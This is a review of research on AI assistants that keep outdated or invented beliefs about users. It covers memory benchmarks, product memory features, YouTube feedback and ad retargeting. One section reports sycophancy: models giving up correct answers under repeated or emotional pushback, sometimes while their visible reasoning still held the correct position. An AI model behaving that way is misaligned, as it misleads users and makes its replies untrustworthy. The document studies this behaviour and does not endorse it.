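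Older and newer models also differ, which the averages don't show. The four newest include GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table pools all the tasks in each group and shows the percentage solved.

| Models | Never raised | Clarified | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Four newest | 60.6 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 54.4 |
| Other four | 50.3 | 46.3 | 38.5 | 45.4 |

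A rejected suggestion lowered scores by about 4 points for the newest four models, no more than a clarifying question did, and by almost 12 points for the other four. The extra harm from rejected suggestions therefore comes mostly from the older and smaller models. The study did not include the strongest models available in December 2026, which might do better still.

The newest models still scored about 6 points lower after accepted changes, but more than half of that drop came from one model's coding tasks, where its score fell from 99% to 44%. The only change in those tasks was a new function name, and the program failed if it used the old one. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better overall after an accepted change than in the uninterrupted conversation.

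Longer discussions lowered scores more, at least for less capable models. Four open models with up to 26 billion parameters lost 21 points after a user suggested and rejected four changes in turn, compared with 8 points after four clarifying exchanges. Four more clarifying exchanges after the user had made a decision also lowered their scores by about 3 points. A wrong idea can thus keep affecting a model's answers later in the conversation.

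The largest loss in the study is harder to interpret. Splitting the tasks into pieces, before any suggestion or question was added, lowered the average score from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% in maths, a far larger drop than GPT-5.5 had in Tack and colleagues' experiment when users revealed maths details late. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest score of all eight models on the split tool tasks, and seven of the eight scored between 36% and 43% on database queries. Scores so unrelated to ability suggest that something about the test, such as the required form of the final answer, held all the models back. The comparisons between the four versions are more trustworthy because they use the same tasks and scoring.

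Chen and colleagues also report a training method, Intent-OPSD, which raised the scores of four open models.

### Giving way to pushback

An assistant can also be too willing to change its answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. The usual test checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects without a good reason.

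A user's objection is some evidence that the assistant's answer is wrong, because users challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. If they do so twice as often, an assistant that was 95% sure of its answer should be about 90% sure after an objection. That is a reason to check the calculation but not to abandon it. A second objection in the same words adds almost no further evidence.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Based on the trend across models, the tendency to abandon correct answers after a simple challenge had shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size. Models' difficulty with instructions spread over several turns had weakened but not disappeared. The effect of a user's preferences on a model's praise had grown stronger, so a wrong inference about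 someone's taste could still distort what the assistant tells them about their work.

A finding can expire in this sense even if it still holds for some models. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of clinical knowledge, challenged models' correct answers with a single line. Most models kept their answers, but one changed its answer on 20% of the questions. The scripts that produced these results are not part of the benchmark's software, so other researchers cannot use that software to reproduce them.

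Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted to each reply. All seven models tested, four of them production systems, gave way more often as the conversation went on. This fits the review's result, since a model may withstand one challenge and yield to the tenth. Emotional appeals were most strongly associated with giving way, although they are not evidence about a fact. When a model's reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position while the reply conceded.

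*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models all gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change, usually at the first objection. This may conflict with the trend in newer models, but it is hard to tell because the report gives no results by model. Illingworth then held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using similar kinds of pressure, and only one of the three gave way.

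An assistant should treat objections about the user's own goals differently from objections about facts. If a user says "I'm not vegetarian", the assistant should drop the inference at once, because the user knows this better than it does. But a user has no special authority over the price of 200 pounds of onions, so if they say "that sum is wrong", the assistant should check the sum. A model that learned to resist both kinds of objection would be more accurate at arithmetic but worse at choosing restaurants for its users. None of these studies compares the two in the same models, so the improvement in resisting factual pushback doesn't show whether newer assistants accept corrections about their users more or less readily.

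### Goals the user never voiced

The experiments on changing tasks mostly measure whether a model can follow stated requirements to one checkable answer. The users in them eventually say everything that matters and announce changes with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" or "Ignore that revision." An assistant that has silently concluded that a user is vegetarian may never get such a clear signal. Tests of long-term memory are closer to that situation, because their users only imply changes over months.

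Of the guesses covered here, the assistant's early ones in the 2025 experiment come closest to unspoken inferences. But the experiment scored only the answers, so a wrong guess counted only if it changed an answer, and a list of restaurants has no single correct answer to check against. The simulated users also seldom told the assistant that it had guessed wrong. Liu and colleagues call them "lazy" because they just gave the next piece of information.

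A closer test would give the assistant the three recipe requests, let it infer the user's diet on its own, and then have the user mention the guest in passing. The researchers could then ask for a lunch recommendation and changes to Saturday's menu. A good assistant would consider steakhouses again for lunch and still plan a meatless meal for the guest.

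## Tests of outdated and invented preferences in long-term memory

Tests of long-term memory give an assistant weeks or months of conversation with a simulated user, whose circumstances change without the user explicitly retracting what they said before. Most of these tests measure outdated beliefs, which were true when the assistant formed them. Two studies from September 2026 measure beliefs that are still true but don't apply to the current request. False inferences, such as concluding that a user is vegetarian when they were only cooking for a vegetarian guest, have received the least attention.

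### Changes the user only implies

STALE, which Chao and colleagues released in May 2026, tests for outdated beliefs. Each of its 400 scenarios contains one implied change, such as the cyclist's broken leg. Language models wrote the user's old and new remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed the two conversations containing these remarks among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

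They put three kinds of question to each model. For the cyclist, these would be:

- *Direct question.* Does the user still cycle to work?
- *Loaded question.* Can you plan the bike's maintenance, given that the user rides it every day?
- *Ordinary request.* How should I get to work this week?

The table shows the percentage of answers that took the change into account. "Same" means both remarks were about the same attribute. "Linked" means the new remark affects the old belief only indirectly, as the broken leg does.

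| Model | Same: direct | Same: loaded | Same: ordinary | Linked: direct | Linked: loaded | Linked: ordinary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 1.5 | 42 | 25 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |

The other five models (GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5) scored between 3% and 15% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best by a wide margin, though it had written the test questions, which may have helped it.

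Scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. For changes to the same attribute, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old belief for granted. None of the other eight models passed more than 5% of the loaded questions.

These low scores probably overstate the problem. If a user writes "since I cycle to work every day", that is newer evidence than the mention of a broken leg, and the assistant may be right to believe it. In STALE, the premise comes from someone else talking about the user, which is weaker evidence but not worthless. The user's bicycle may also need maintenance while the leg heals.

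The ordinary requests are closer to real use, because users seldom ask an assistant to check its beliefs before answering. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) found a similar difficulty with facts about the world. AI agents that could search the web had to make recommendations when a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. They did up to 27.5 points worse than when asked about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched for changes to the relevant fact. An assistant planning a commute similarly needs to check its belief that the user cycles.

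STALE measures whether an assistant keeps outdated beliefs, but not whether it discards beliefs that are still true. The old belief is invalid in every scenario, so an assistant that declared every old belief out of date would answer all the direct questions correctly. In real use, that assistant would also drop many true beliefs.

Chao and colleagues also treat weak evidence as conclusive in some scenarios. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. They count this as invalidating the belief that the user lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Suppose someone who had moved away would be ten times as likely to make the remark as someone who still lived there. An assistant that was 95% sure the user lived in Portland would then still be 66% sure, and should ask whether the user has moved.

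### Failing to recall and failing to revise

A model may give an outdated answer because it missed the user's new remark, or because it found the remark but still answered from older information. Chao and colleagues investigated this in LightMem, a system that stores notes from conversations and retrieves them when a question arrives. LightMem scored 17.8%, the highest of the five existing memory systems they tested with GPT-4o mini. The other four, Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and Mem0, scored between 5% and 8%, while GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% when it read the conversation history directly.

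LightMem could first revise the outdated note when the new remark came in. It retrieved the three most closely related notes, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. But it flagged only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update, so it both found and flagged the outdated note in about 2% of cases. Otherwise, the outdated note stayed in the store alongside the new one.

LightMem had a second chance to use the new evidence when someone asked a question. For direct questions, the 20 notes it retrieved included the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in 5.2%. This is expected of a system that searches by similarity, because a question about cycling resembles a note about cycling more than a note about a broken leg. Even when the retrieved notes included the new evidence, the system failed 56% of direct questions,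 79% of ordinary requests and 99% of loaded questions.

On ordinary requests, which don't mention the old belief, most answers were wrong even though the old evidence ranked first only 25.5% of the time, so better ranking would not have been enough. The system needed to determine which of the two notes was current. CUPMem, a memory system that the same researchers built, does this when the new remark arrives.

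Models that read the whole history themselves may also put off this decision. In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that control how much one part of a text influences the processing of another. The models gave weight to both the old and the new conversation when processing the question, but gave much less weight to the old conversation when processing the new one. This suggests that they compared the two mainly when a question required it. If so, the assistant can miss the change again each time the user makes a request. When the models answered ordinary requests correctly, they tended to give relatively more weight to the new conversation, but the analysis used at most 20 examples per group and can't show that attention caused the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

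*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, April 2026) separates recall from revision by testing both unchanged and outdated preferences. It contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history that averages about 163,000 tokens. A program records each user's preferences and changes some of them after events such as a new job. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. The model must then pick which of five replies suits the user now.

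When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies matches the old preference. A model that had forgotten the preference and guessed would choose this reply in about 25% of its wrong answers. A model that remembered the old preference but failed to update it would choose it more often. All 25 models chose it more often than chance, in an average of 38.2% of their wrong answers.

This is good evidence that models fail to revise some preferences, but this failure accounts for a minority of their mistakes. If their other wrong answers were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, sticking to the old preference would explain about 18% of all wrong answers, and chance would explain the rest of the 38.2%. Models also scored only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the test's difficulty was present even when the user's preference had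 stayed the same.

Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that the main obstacle is keeping track of the user's current state. Their best support comes from a version with shorter histories, in which the gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points and the old value accounted for 47.7% of wrong answers. The models in that version had to recall preferences from no more than two weeks earlier, so forgetting what the user said months ago can't explain the result.

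The overall scores are harder to interpret. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. How the researchers selected questions helps explain the low scores. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history, which left 9% of the candidates. This favours questions where the reply that looks best on its own is wrong, and a model that uses the history poorly will tend to pick that reply. When the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

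People found the questions difficult too, with groups of three annotators choosing the correct reply by majority vote 56% to 64% of the time. In one example that shows why, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia likes supportive replies in the form of stories. After a fire, an award and a decision to run for city council, the program changes this preference to step-by-step action plans. She then asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate. The reply marked as correct tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and offers a short mantra, which doesn't look much like an action plan. Running for council also doesn't show that she has stopped liking stories. An assistant could reasonably keep the old preference here, though it would be better to ask her.

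Users also tell assistants to forget things. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) covers both outdated and deleted information in Memora, a test with ten simulated users whose histories last a week, a month or three months. The three-month histories average almost 2,000 conversations and 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember, of which 18% are updates and 19% are deletions. In one case, a user grows bored of Christopher Nolan's films and later asks for something to watch.

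Memora's scoring counts both errors. For each question, the researchers list the current facts that a good answer should include and the outdated ones it should leave out:

score = P − λ × (1 − A)

P is the share of current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of current and outdated facts. The score can't fall below zero. Suppose a question has three current facts and two outdated ones, so λ is 0.4. An answer with all three current facts and one outdated fact scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The same answer would score 100% on an ordinary recall test. An answer with two current facts and no outdated ones scores 67%.

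This formula always penalizes leaving out one current fact more than repeating one outdated fact, however harmful each mistake would be. An assistant tuned to this score would therefore tend to keep old beliefs, which makes more sense for a nut allergy than for an old taste in films.

Uddin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-32B, along with six memory systems that used GPT-4o mini. The models and systems often reused invalid information, and adding a memory system helped only slightly.

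In all these tests, the user says something that reveals the change, even if only indirectly. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that many memory systems revise their notes only when a new message comes in, which it calls "trigger blindness". The paper concerns agents that work with other applications, whose records can change without anyone telling the agent. For example, a guest might cancel Saturday's dinner in a shared calendar while the assistant keeps planning a vegetarian menu. The paper also lists several other tests of outdated memory, including Supersede, which examines updates to facts about a user.

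### True preferences that do not apply

Lu and colleagues built PairPref, a test made of 1,227 pairs of situations involving 45 preferences. In each pair, the assistant should follow the stored preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. One situation involves a coffee enthusiast who has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. A model that always follows preferences or always ignores them fails every pair.

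Each model took the test twice, once choosing among four replies and once writing its own. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model got both situations right, and how often its own replies used the preference in both situations.

| Model | Both right when choosing | Both right when writing | Used the preference in both when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
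| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

These models are newer than those tested in STALE and HorizonBench, so recent progress has not eliminated the problem. The preference was always among the 16 memories the model received, so a failure to retrieve it cannot explain the results.

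The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the written answers had to meet a stricter standard. An answer failed if it relied even implicitly on a preference it should have set aside. The researchers also excluded pairs with a hedged answer, such as one that recommended different things depending on whether the user had company. An assistant unsure of the situation may have good reason to hedge.

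Some failures are disputable, as the coffee example shows. When Claude Opus 5 chose among replies, it picked the ordinary drip coffee that the user could afford. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user had asked what to order at that counter, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice. Other failures may be less debatable. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

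A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's success rate when writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, and Claude Opus 5's rate of misapplying the preference when choosing an option fell from 11.5% to 3.6%. However, seven of the eight models also chose the preferred option less often when it was appropriate, so the improvement came partly from models following preferences less often overall.

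Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models misapply preferences that they can recognize as unsuitable. They used two existing tests, BenchPreS and RPEval. BenchPreS examines whether a user's style preferences belong in formal communication. The researchers asked four open models to decide which preferences applied, to write an answer, or to do both in that order. A judge model then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for leakage, their term for how strongly it reflected preferences that did not apply. The table gives the results on BenchPreS.

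| Model | Unsuitable preferences identified, deciding only | The same, when an answer must follow | Leakage, answering only | Leakage, deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.8 |

Gemma identified almost every unsuitable preference when asked only to decide whether each one applied, but when asked only to write an answer, its use of them scored near the top of the scale. The models' internal activations still contained the relevant information as they prepared to write, since simple classifiers could detect from those activations whether each preference applied.

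The middle columns show that the requirement to answer changed the decision itself. To measure this change, Jang and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities the model gave to the labels "apply" and "suppress":

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model will apply the preference. Telling the model that it would have to write an answer raised the score for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike, even before it had written anything. The effect remained when the researchers compared this instruction with one that only required the model to write "Task completed" after deciding. The scores still separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, so the models had mainly become too likely to apply preferences.

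For example, adding 2 to the score multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a model that gave a preference a 25% chance of being suitable would instead give it a 71% chance and apply it. Subtracting 2 would restore the original judgement. Jang and colleagues estimated a single correction from a separate set of examples and subtracted it from every score. This reduced leakage and largely preserved the use of suitable preferences. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and the right correction may differ for other kinds of request.

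Making the model decide before it answers requires no such access, and it reduced leakage for all four models on both tests. But it can also make a model leave out suitable preferences. On BenchPreS, Gemma applied only 64% of them when it had to decide and then answer, compared with 88% when it only had to decide. Extra reasoning was less helpful, as giving another model, GPT-OSS-20B, more room to reason left its leakage almost unchanged.

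### Preferences the user never had

All the beliefs in the STALE, HorizonBench, Memora and PairPref scenarios come from something the user said or from a preference the researchers specified as true. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) instead presents MirageBench, an August 2026 test of what models make up, which comes closest to measuring false inferences. The test gives a model three facts about a user and asks it to do something personal with them. A model told that someone is a software engineer, went climbing at the weekend and has a cat that spilled their coffee might add that they are single, like indie rock and live in a minimalist apartment.

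The test has 150 invented users and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift and writing a dating profile. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 143,616 claims in the answers restated the evidence, extended it by one reasonable step, rested on a stereotype or had no basis. Sun and colleagues call the last two kinds of claim over-inference. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time about whether a claim counted as over-inference.

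All 12 models over-inferred in 35% to 49% of their claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate (35.1%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (35.4%), GPT-5.4 nano (37.6%) and GPT-5.5 (38.5%). GLM-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro came next, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate (48.7%). Claims with no basis were about three times as common as claims based on stereotypes. Every model also over-inferred more about users who fitted a common stereotype than about those who defied one, by about 8 percentage points on average. A plausible explanation is that the models assumed users who fitted part of a stereotype also fitted the rest of it.

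Over-inference depended more on the task than on the model, ranging from 27% for concrete tasks such as choosing a gift to 59% for imaginative ones such as describing the user's apartment. Nobody can describe an apartment from three facts that don't mention it, so a model has to invent details, ask or refuse. The 59% figure therefore partly measures how readily models comply with an impossible request. Invented details also do little harm if the user sees them and the assistant doesn't save them.

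MirageBench counts a claim as over-inference if the three facts don't support it, even when the claim matches the user's full profile. In the vegetarian example, one request for meatless recipes would be weak evidence even if the user were vegetarian. The rates therefore measure how often models go beyond their evidence, and the share of claims that were false could be quite different.

One possible safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before saving them. The models' checks usually gave some useful information about which claims were unsupported, but their accuracy varied widely. They could also greatly underestimate how many claims were unsupported. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classified 48.7% that way. Sun and colleagues also found that models reporting less over-inference tended to commit more of it, but with only 12 models, the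 uncertainty range includes no relationship.

A smaller experiment tracked invented attributes in a stored profile. Each model talked with a user for eight rounds and updated the profile after each one. In nine of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew roughly linearly, by about 5 to 15 per round, which would leave 40 to 120 in the profile by the end. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier inferences.

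This is weak evidence that models keep false inferences, because the experiment used only two invented users and the prompt told the models to preserve existing attributes. Two other models removed 70% to 82% of earlier inferences despite that instruction, but these rates don't show whether the removed inferences were all false or included some sound ones.

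## What deployed assistants, recommenders and advertisements do

Researchers invented the users in these memory tests, so the tests can't measure how often real products make wrong inferences about people. The companies that make real products provide some evidence by publishing rules for their models and explaining to users how to correct what an assistant remembers. Researchers have also studied chat histories that users donated. Video sites and online shops provide older evidence, because they inferred what people want long before chat assistants existed.

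### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describe how each company intends its models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. By that standard, if a user asks for three vegetarian recipes, an assistant could reasonably choose ones that go well together, but it would be reading too much into the request if it concluded that the user never eats meat.

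OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, it says, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. This fits the earlier calculation, which requires more certainty for riskier actions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which the loaded questions about the cyclist also tested.

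These documents set out aims, but models from both companies fell well short of them in MirageBench, often inventing details about users. What happens to a wrong guess after a product saves it also depends on how the memory system works.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that these notes tend to become outdated. In 2025, the company added a background process called dreaming, which builds memories from many past chats. It began introducing a more capable version in June 2026. After a trip, the new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026." The assistant then stops recommending takeaways in Singapore but keeps the visit in memory.

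Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own tests of its 2025 and 2026 memory systems. Long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Since recall improved too, the new system probably didn't become more current just by forgetting more.

None of these tests is designed to detect invented preferences. OpenAI's example checks whether a vegetarian user who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones, so an assistant that assumed every user was vegetarian would pass.

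Claude's older memory was a summary that it refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a replacement in August 2026. Claude now writes short files on separate topics during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation reflects it. Users can read, edit or delete each file.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, so a user with a nut allergy has to change that setting or mention the allergy again whenever it matters. The default protects privacy, but it has the same practical effect as Claude dropping a true belief about the user.

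Some organizations also set a retention period for their chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, for many of these organizations, Claude deletes memory entries that nobody has updated within that period. The same period applies to every entry, although some facts may stay true much longer than others.

If a user connects other Google products, Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can use their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Gemini can also refer to past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported that this ability was becoming available to free users outside Europe in February.

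Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that Gemini might wrongly infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that the user loves golf, when they are there only because they love their son. The photos have a common cause, as the three recipe requests did. Google adds that Gemini may have trouble with changes in relationships, such as divorces, which would leave it with outdated inferences. MediaPost reports that Google also found a tendency to rely too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate, which the company calls "tunnel vision."

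### Finding and removing an inference

Users have some ways to see what these products have remembered, but they can't always trace a reply back to the belief behind it.

| Product | What the user can inspect | What can survive when the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of its memory, and some of the sources behind a reply | A separate saved memory |
| Claude | Every memory topic, and links to past chats that it searched | Memory topics it wrote from the chat |
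| Gemini | Information the user asked it to save, past chats, and a label on replies that used saved information | The same information in a connected app |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. It also says that ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to refine a web search for restaurants, so a wrong belief about the user's diet could remove steakhouses before the user sees any results. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini's label can also be wrong.

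An assistant can help by giving its reasons in the reply. In OpenAI's example of a personalized trip to Singapore, ChatGPT ranks the city's hawker centres (open-air food halls) last because they don't suit the user's "seating preferences." A user who has no such preferences can object. Gemini also has a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates the reply without personal information. Comparing the two replies could reveal that the first left out restaurants.

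Removing a belief can take several steps. If a user deletes only the conversation about the three recipes, ChatGPT may still have a saved memory that the user is vegetarian. If the user deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may still use the conversation to personalize later replies. OpenAI therefore tells users who want to remove information to delete it everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps.

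Claude's new memory is easier to inspect than the old one, but deleting a chat now removes less. In the old system, Claude updated its summary within a day to leave out deleted conversations. In the new system, the topics it wrote from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too. An incorrect note can therefore remain after the user has deleted the conversation that would have shown where it came from.

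Google tells Gemini users who want to remove information to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. Removing the belief about golf this way would require disconnecting Google Photos. Gemini would then also lose everything it had correctly learned from the photos, so telling it "I don't like golf" is usually better. But that statement doesn't explain the many photos of golf courses, as "I'm there to watch my son" would.

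ChatGPT users can also choose "Don't mention this again," which reduces future references to something without deleting its source. This suits a true belief that the user is tired of hearing about, but it is a poor way to correct a false one because the source could still affect replies that don't mention the belief.

A change to the memory system can also disrupt preferences that were correct. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user said they relied on saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and called the move to a summary "really disruptive." We can't tell from one complaint how common the problem is, but an automatic summary gives users less control over exact instructions than a list they have checked.

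### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories from ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people a right to copies of their personal data, and donated them to the study. Of the 80, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total.

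ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember," "save" and "add to memory." This method could miss less direct requests and possibly those in languages other than English, which 30 of the 65 users mainly wrote in. The true figure may be somewhat lower, but users are unlikely to have asked for more than a small minority of the entries.

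GPT-4o classified the contents, and two of the researchers checked a sample. The model labeled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded what Dash and colleagues call desires, which include preferences, aspirations and goals. So about 38% of all the entries recorded something the user supposedly wanted.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average fraction of an entry's words that appeared in the user's history, including earlier memory entries. When they compared each entry only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the average was 63%.

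The remaining 16% is therefore not the share of memories that were false. Some of it may be harmless rewording, such as "the user" in place of "I." A false memory that the user is vegetarian can also have a high overlap, because "vegetarian" appears in a request for vegetarian recipes. And because the comparison includes earlier entries, a new false memory can look well grounded if it repeats an old one.

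The researchers' second measure is more useful. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two groups contain about 185 entries, or almost three for each user who had any. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana," which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. That guess is probably right, though the user could have been choosing music for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, and ChatGPT saved the job it had chosen, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. Some entries rated as unsupported may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did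 not see.

Even a well-supported entry may be false, and the researchers did not ask users whether the entries were true. They also identified entries when ChatGPT saved them, so they could not tell how long each one lasted or whether it made later answers worse.

The sample was also limited to people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, most of them from Europe or the United States. People who donate their chat histories may be less concerned about privacy than other users. The results describe ChatGPT's separate saved notes, so they may not apply to the 2026 system's summaries. Still, the study shows that ChatGPT routinely recorded what real users wanted without being asked, and that a noticeable minority of those records went beyond the evidence.

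### Telling YouTube to stop

YouTube recommends videos based on what people watch. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested the site's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers, who used a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four existing kinds of feedback or nothing. The researchers then used a model trained on people's judgements of similarity to measure how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. The table shows how many of these unwanted recommendations each kind of feedback prevented, compared with sending nothing.

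| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective option rejected a whole channel, which may also have removed videos the user would have liked. Removing a video from the watch history worked better than disliking it, as one would expect if YouTube still counted a disliked video as evidence of interest. But confirming this would require access to YouTube's internal system, which the study lacked. Some of the similar videos may also have been welcome, because a person can reject one cooking video and still enjoy cooking.

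Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick reached a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, a later audit that used automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to get rid of that topic. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. However, 44% of the 300 adult YouTube users surveyed in the United States did not know the button existed.

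The difference between 11% and 88% is probably due largely to how the studies were designed. The automated accounts had short histories with one dominant interest, and they kept pressing the same button. Mozilla's volunteers had longer and more varied histories, and they could go on watching similar videos after rejecting one. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two studies. The automated accounts show that the button can work, but Mozilla's result better reflects what people experienced in 2022.

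### Advertising what someone has already bought

*Ad retargeting* means showing people advertisements for products they looked at earlier. When someone views a refrigerator in an online shop, code on the page can identify the product to an advertising company. If the same browser later opens a news site, the company can recognize the browser and show an advertisement for that refrigerator.

The advertiser infers that the person still wants a refrigerator. If the person has since bought one from a local shop, the advertiser may have no way of knowing. Even a purchase from the same online shop may not correct the inference, because a recommendation system can count it as another sign of interest in refrigerators.

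Advertisers can also infer too specific a goal before a person has bought anything. *When Does Retargeting Work?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2013) analysed a field experiment by an online travel company. Advertisements for the products that people had viewed were less effective on average than general advertisements for the company. The product advertisements no longer did worse once people had visited review sites, which suggested that these people had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

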